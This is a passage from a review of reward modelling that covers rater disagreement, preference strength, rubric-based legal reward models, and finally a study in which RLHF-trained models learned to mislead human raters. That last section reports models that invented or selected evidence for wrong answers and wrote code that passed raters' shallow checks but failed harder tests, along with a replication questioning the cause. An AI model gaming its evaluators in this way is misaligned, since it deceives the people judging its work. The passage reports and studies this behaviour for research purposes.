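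Majority voting contributes to the problem. If 60% of raters prefer an answer, it wins the majority of five votes about 68% of the time, so the reward gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77. Training on every individual vote made the models less confident. On MultiPref, the predicted chance for an agreed winner fell from 79% to 67%. But the models still couldn't recognise contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

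A single gap between two answers' rewards can't distinguish a pair on which nearly everybody is indifferent from one that splits raters into two camps. A model trained on the average of two psychiatrists' scores of 2 and 4 learns a 3 that neither gave. Zhang and colleagues therefore built on the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which predicts a mean and a spread for each answer. Zhang and colleagues' model also learns from ties and from whether a preference is slight or clear. It treats a reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear one.

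Suppose the warning is ahead of the reassurance by 1 on average. The model predicts that 7% of raters will prefer the reassurance if the standard deviation of the difference is 1, and 31% if it is 3.

On MultiPref, this model predicted preferences as accurately as a standard one (66.4% against 66.3%) and identified contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.615. The original method reached 53.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.549 on the same data. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the probability of each of the five scores reached an AUROC of 0.648. These are improvements, but at 0.615, a model comparing a contested pair with an uncontested one still ranks the uncontested pair as more contested almost four times in ten. It could help a developer choose which pairs to send to more raters, but it's too unreliable to use for choosing which labels to delete.

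LLM judges are no better at recognising when raters disagree. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer whose policy is to refuse whenever a substantial group objects would therefore lose points on a benchmark that uses such a judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested prompts from general benchmarks.

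### Strength of preference

Disagreement can also indicate how strong a preference is. The ResponseRank method of Kaufmann and colleagues assumes that an answer all four MultiPref raters chose is further ahead of its rival than one only three chose. Instead of treating each comparison separately, it ranks comparisons by the strength of the preference and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking. For a strong comparison with reward gap s₁ and a weaker one with gap s₂, the chance of the correct order is:

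P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, placed at the bottom of the ranking. It ensures that the winners also get the higher rewards. Gaps of 2 and 1 give the ranking a probability of 0.49. If the model swaps these gaps, it still picks both winners correctly, but the probability drops to 0.22 and the loss rises. With only one comparison in the ranking, the formula becomes Bradley–Terry.

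This raised the RewardBench 2 benchmark score by 3.0 percentage points over the standard method, and matched that method's result with about 30% fewer pairs. Other signals of preference strength worked less well. The raters' own labels of "slightly" or "clearly" better raised the score by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times, which should be shorter for strong preferences, didn't help, perhaps because MultiPref's raters also had to fill in other parts of the form. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the new reward models.

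The 30% figure makes the method look cheaper than it is, because a developer needs several votes per pair to measure agreement. The method also treats agreement as a measure of how strong a preference is, which is questionable when the votes come from different pools. If both experts strongly prefer the warning and one of the two crowdworkers prefers the reassurance, the method ranks the preference for the warning below a unanimous but mild preference about layout.

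Wang and colleagues used preference strength more simply, multiplying the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 so that a "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Their reward model scored 92.7 on the original RewardBench with this weighting and 91.5 without it. Requiring a larger reward gap for stronger preferences brought no improvement.

### Rubrics and labels from LLM judges

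A developer can also replace comparisons with a rubric reward, in which a language model scores each answer against written criteria. The rubric's author decides how many points each fault loses. If HealthBench's criteria were used as a reward, for instance, an answer recommending a double dose of warfarin would lose eight points because a physician chose that number. Lay votes could no longer outweigh the physician's judgment, but training would not discourage harms that the physician forgot to list.

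Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, combine criteria with comparisons. Their September 2026 paper starts from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage. For each question they prepared six sets of legal passages, three with the supporting passage and three without it. Four language models wrote 2,400 answers, which an LLM judge labelled on four points:

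1. whether the model attempted an answer or declined
2. whether the passages supported what it wrote
3. whether its legal conclusion was correct
4. whether it included the necessary conditions and exceptions

The first point on which two answers differed determined the winner. If the supporting passage was missing, declining to answer beat any attempt. These rules produced 1,220 preference pairs.

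Ordering the criteria means deciding what matters most in legal advice. In this order, a wrong answer that the passages fully support ranks above a correct answer that they only partly support. A lawyer might want that ranking in a tool that summarises documents but reject it in one that advises clients.

Franzone and colleagues had four LLM judges label all the answers. Pairs built from the other judges' labels kept the same winner in 91.7% of cases and reversed it in 1.2%. The judges were far more consistent than MultiPref's human raters, but they might share mistakes. No legal expert checked the labels, and Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between judges can't replace such a check. Experts influenced the labels only through the questions, passages and reference answers.

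The first reward models trained on these pairs were poor because the answers differed in length, a problem unrelated to law. Refusals are usually short, and the training method, DPO, adds up the log-probabilities of the words in an answer. At an average of −0.5 per word, a 20-word refusal gets −10 and a 200-word answer gets −100, regardless of quality. The model can therefore learn to tell answers apart by length instead of by how well they are supported. After training on the original legal pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model picked the right answer 61.9% of the time, up from 59.3%. When the researchers rewrote refusals and losing answers to match the length of good ones, accuracy rose to 81.8%, and to 84.9% with general data added.

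Franzone and colleagues' description of the scoring suggests that the test also contained rewritten refusals, so part of this gain may come from recognising the wording of those refusals. Two tests on American law are a better check. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, and from 56.4% to 60.7% on bar exam questions, though the second increase is within the margin of error. Learning to check an answer against a passage apparently transfers better than legal reasoning does. They tested only how well the models choose between answers, and didn't use the models to train a legal chatbot.

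### Approval without correctness

A language model trained with a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. In the best-known experiment on this, two years ago, Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the answers before and after training. The tasks were the reading test, in which raters had three minutes for a long story, and programming, in which ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

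Training raised people's approval rate by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the reading test and by 14.3 points on programming, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, people approved 70.2% of the wrong answers about stories, up from 46.7%. The trained models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers.

The programming task shows how a reward can reproduce the raters' checking habits. In a pilot, the students tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest official tests. The trained model wrote programs that passed the students' checks but failed harder tests, and its code was more difficult to read.

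A later replication, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the reward model for the reading test never received the story. It received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it against the story. The language model received only the first few hundred words of each story, which, according to GPT-4o, weren't enough to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. In the programming task, the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

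Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from including the full text. Wen told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't had the full stories either, but those judges had other aids.

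The replication covers only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues accept that, in general, training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their result changes what the experiment implies about lay labels. The repaired reward model was trained on votes from website visitors, not experts on the stories, and using it in training still made the answers more accurate once the reward model had the text needed to check them.
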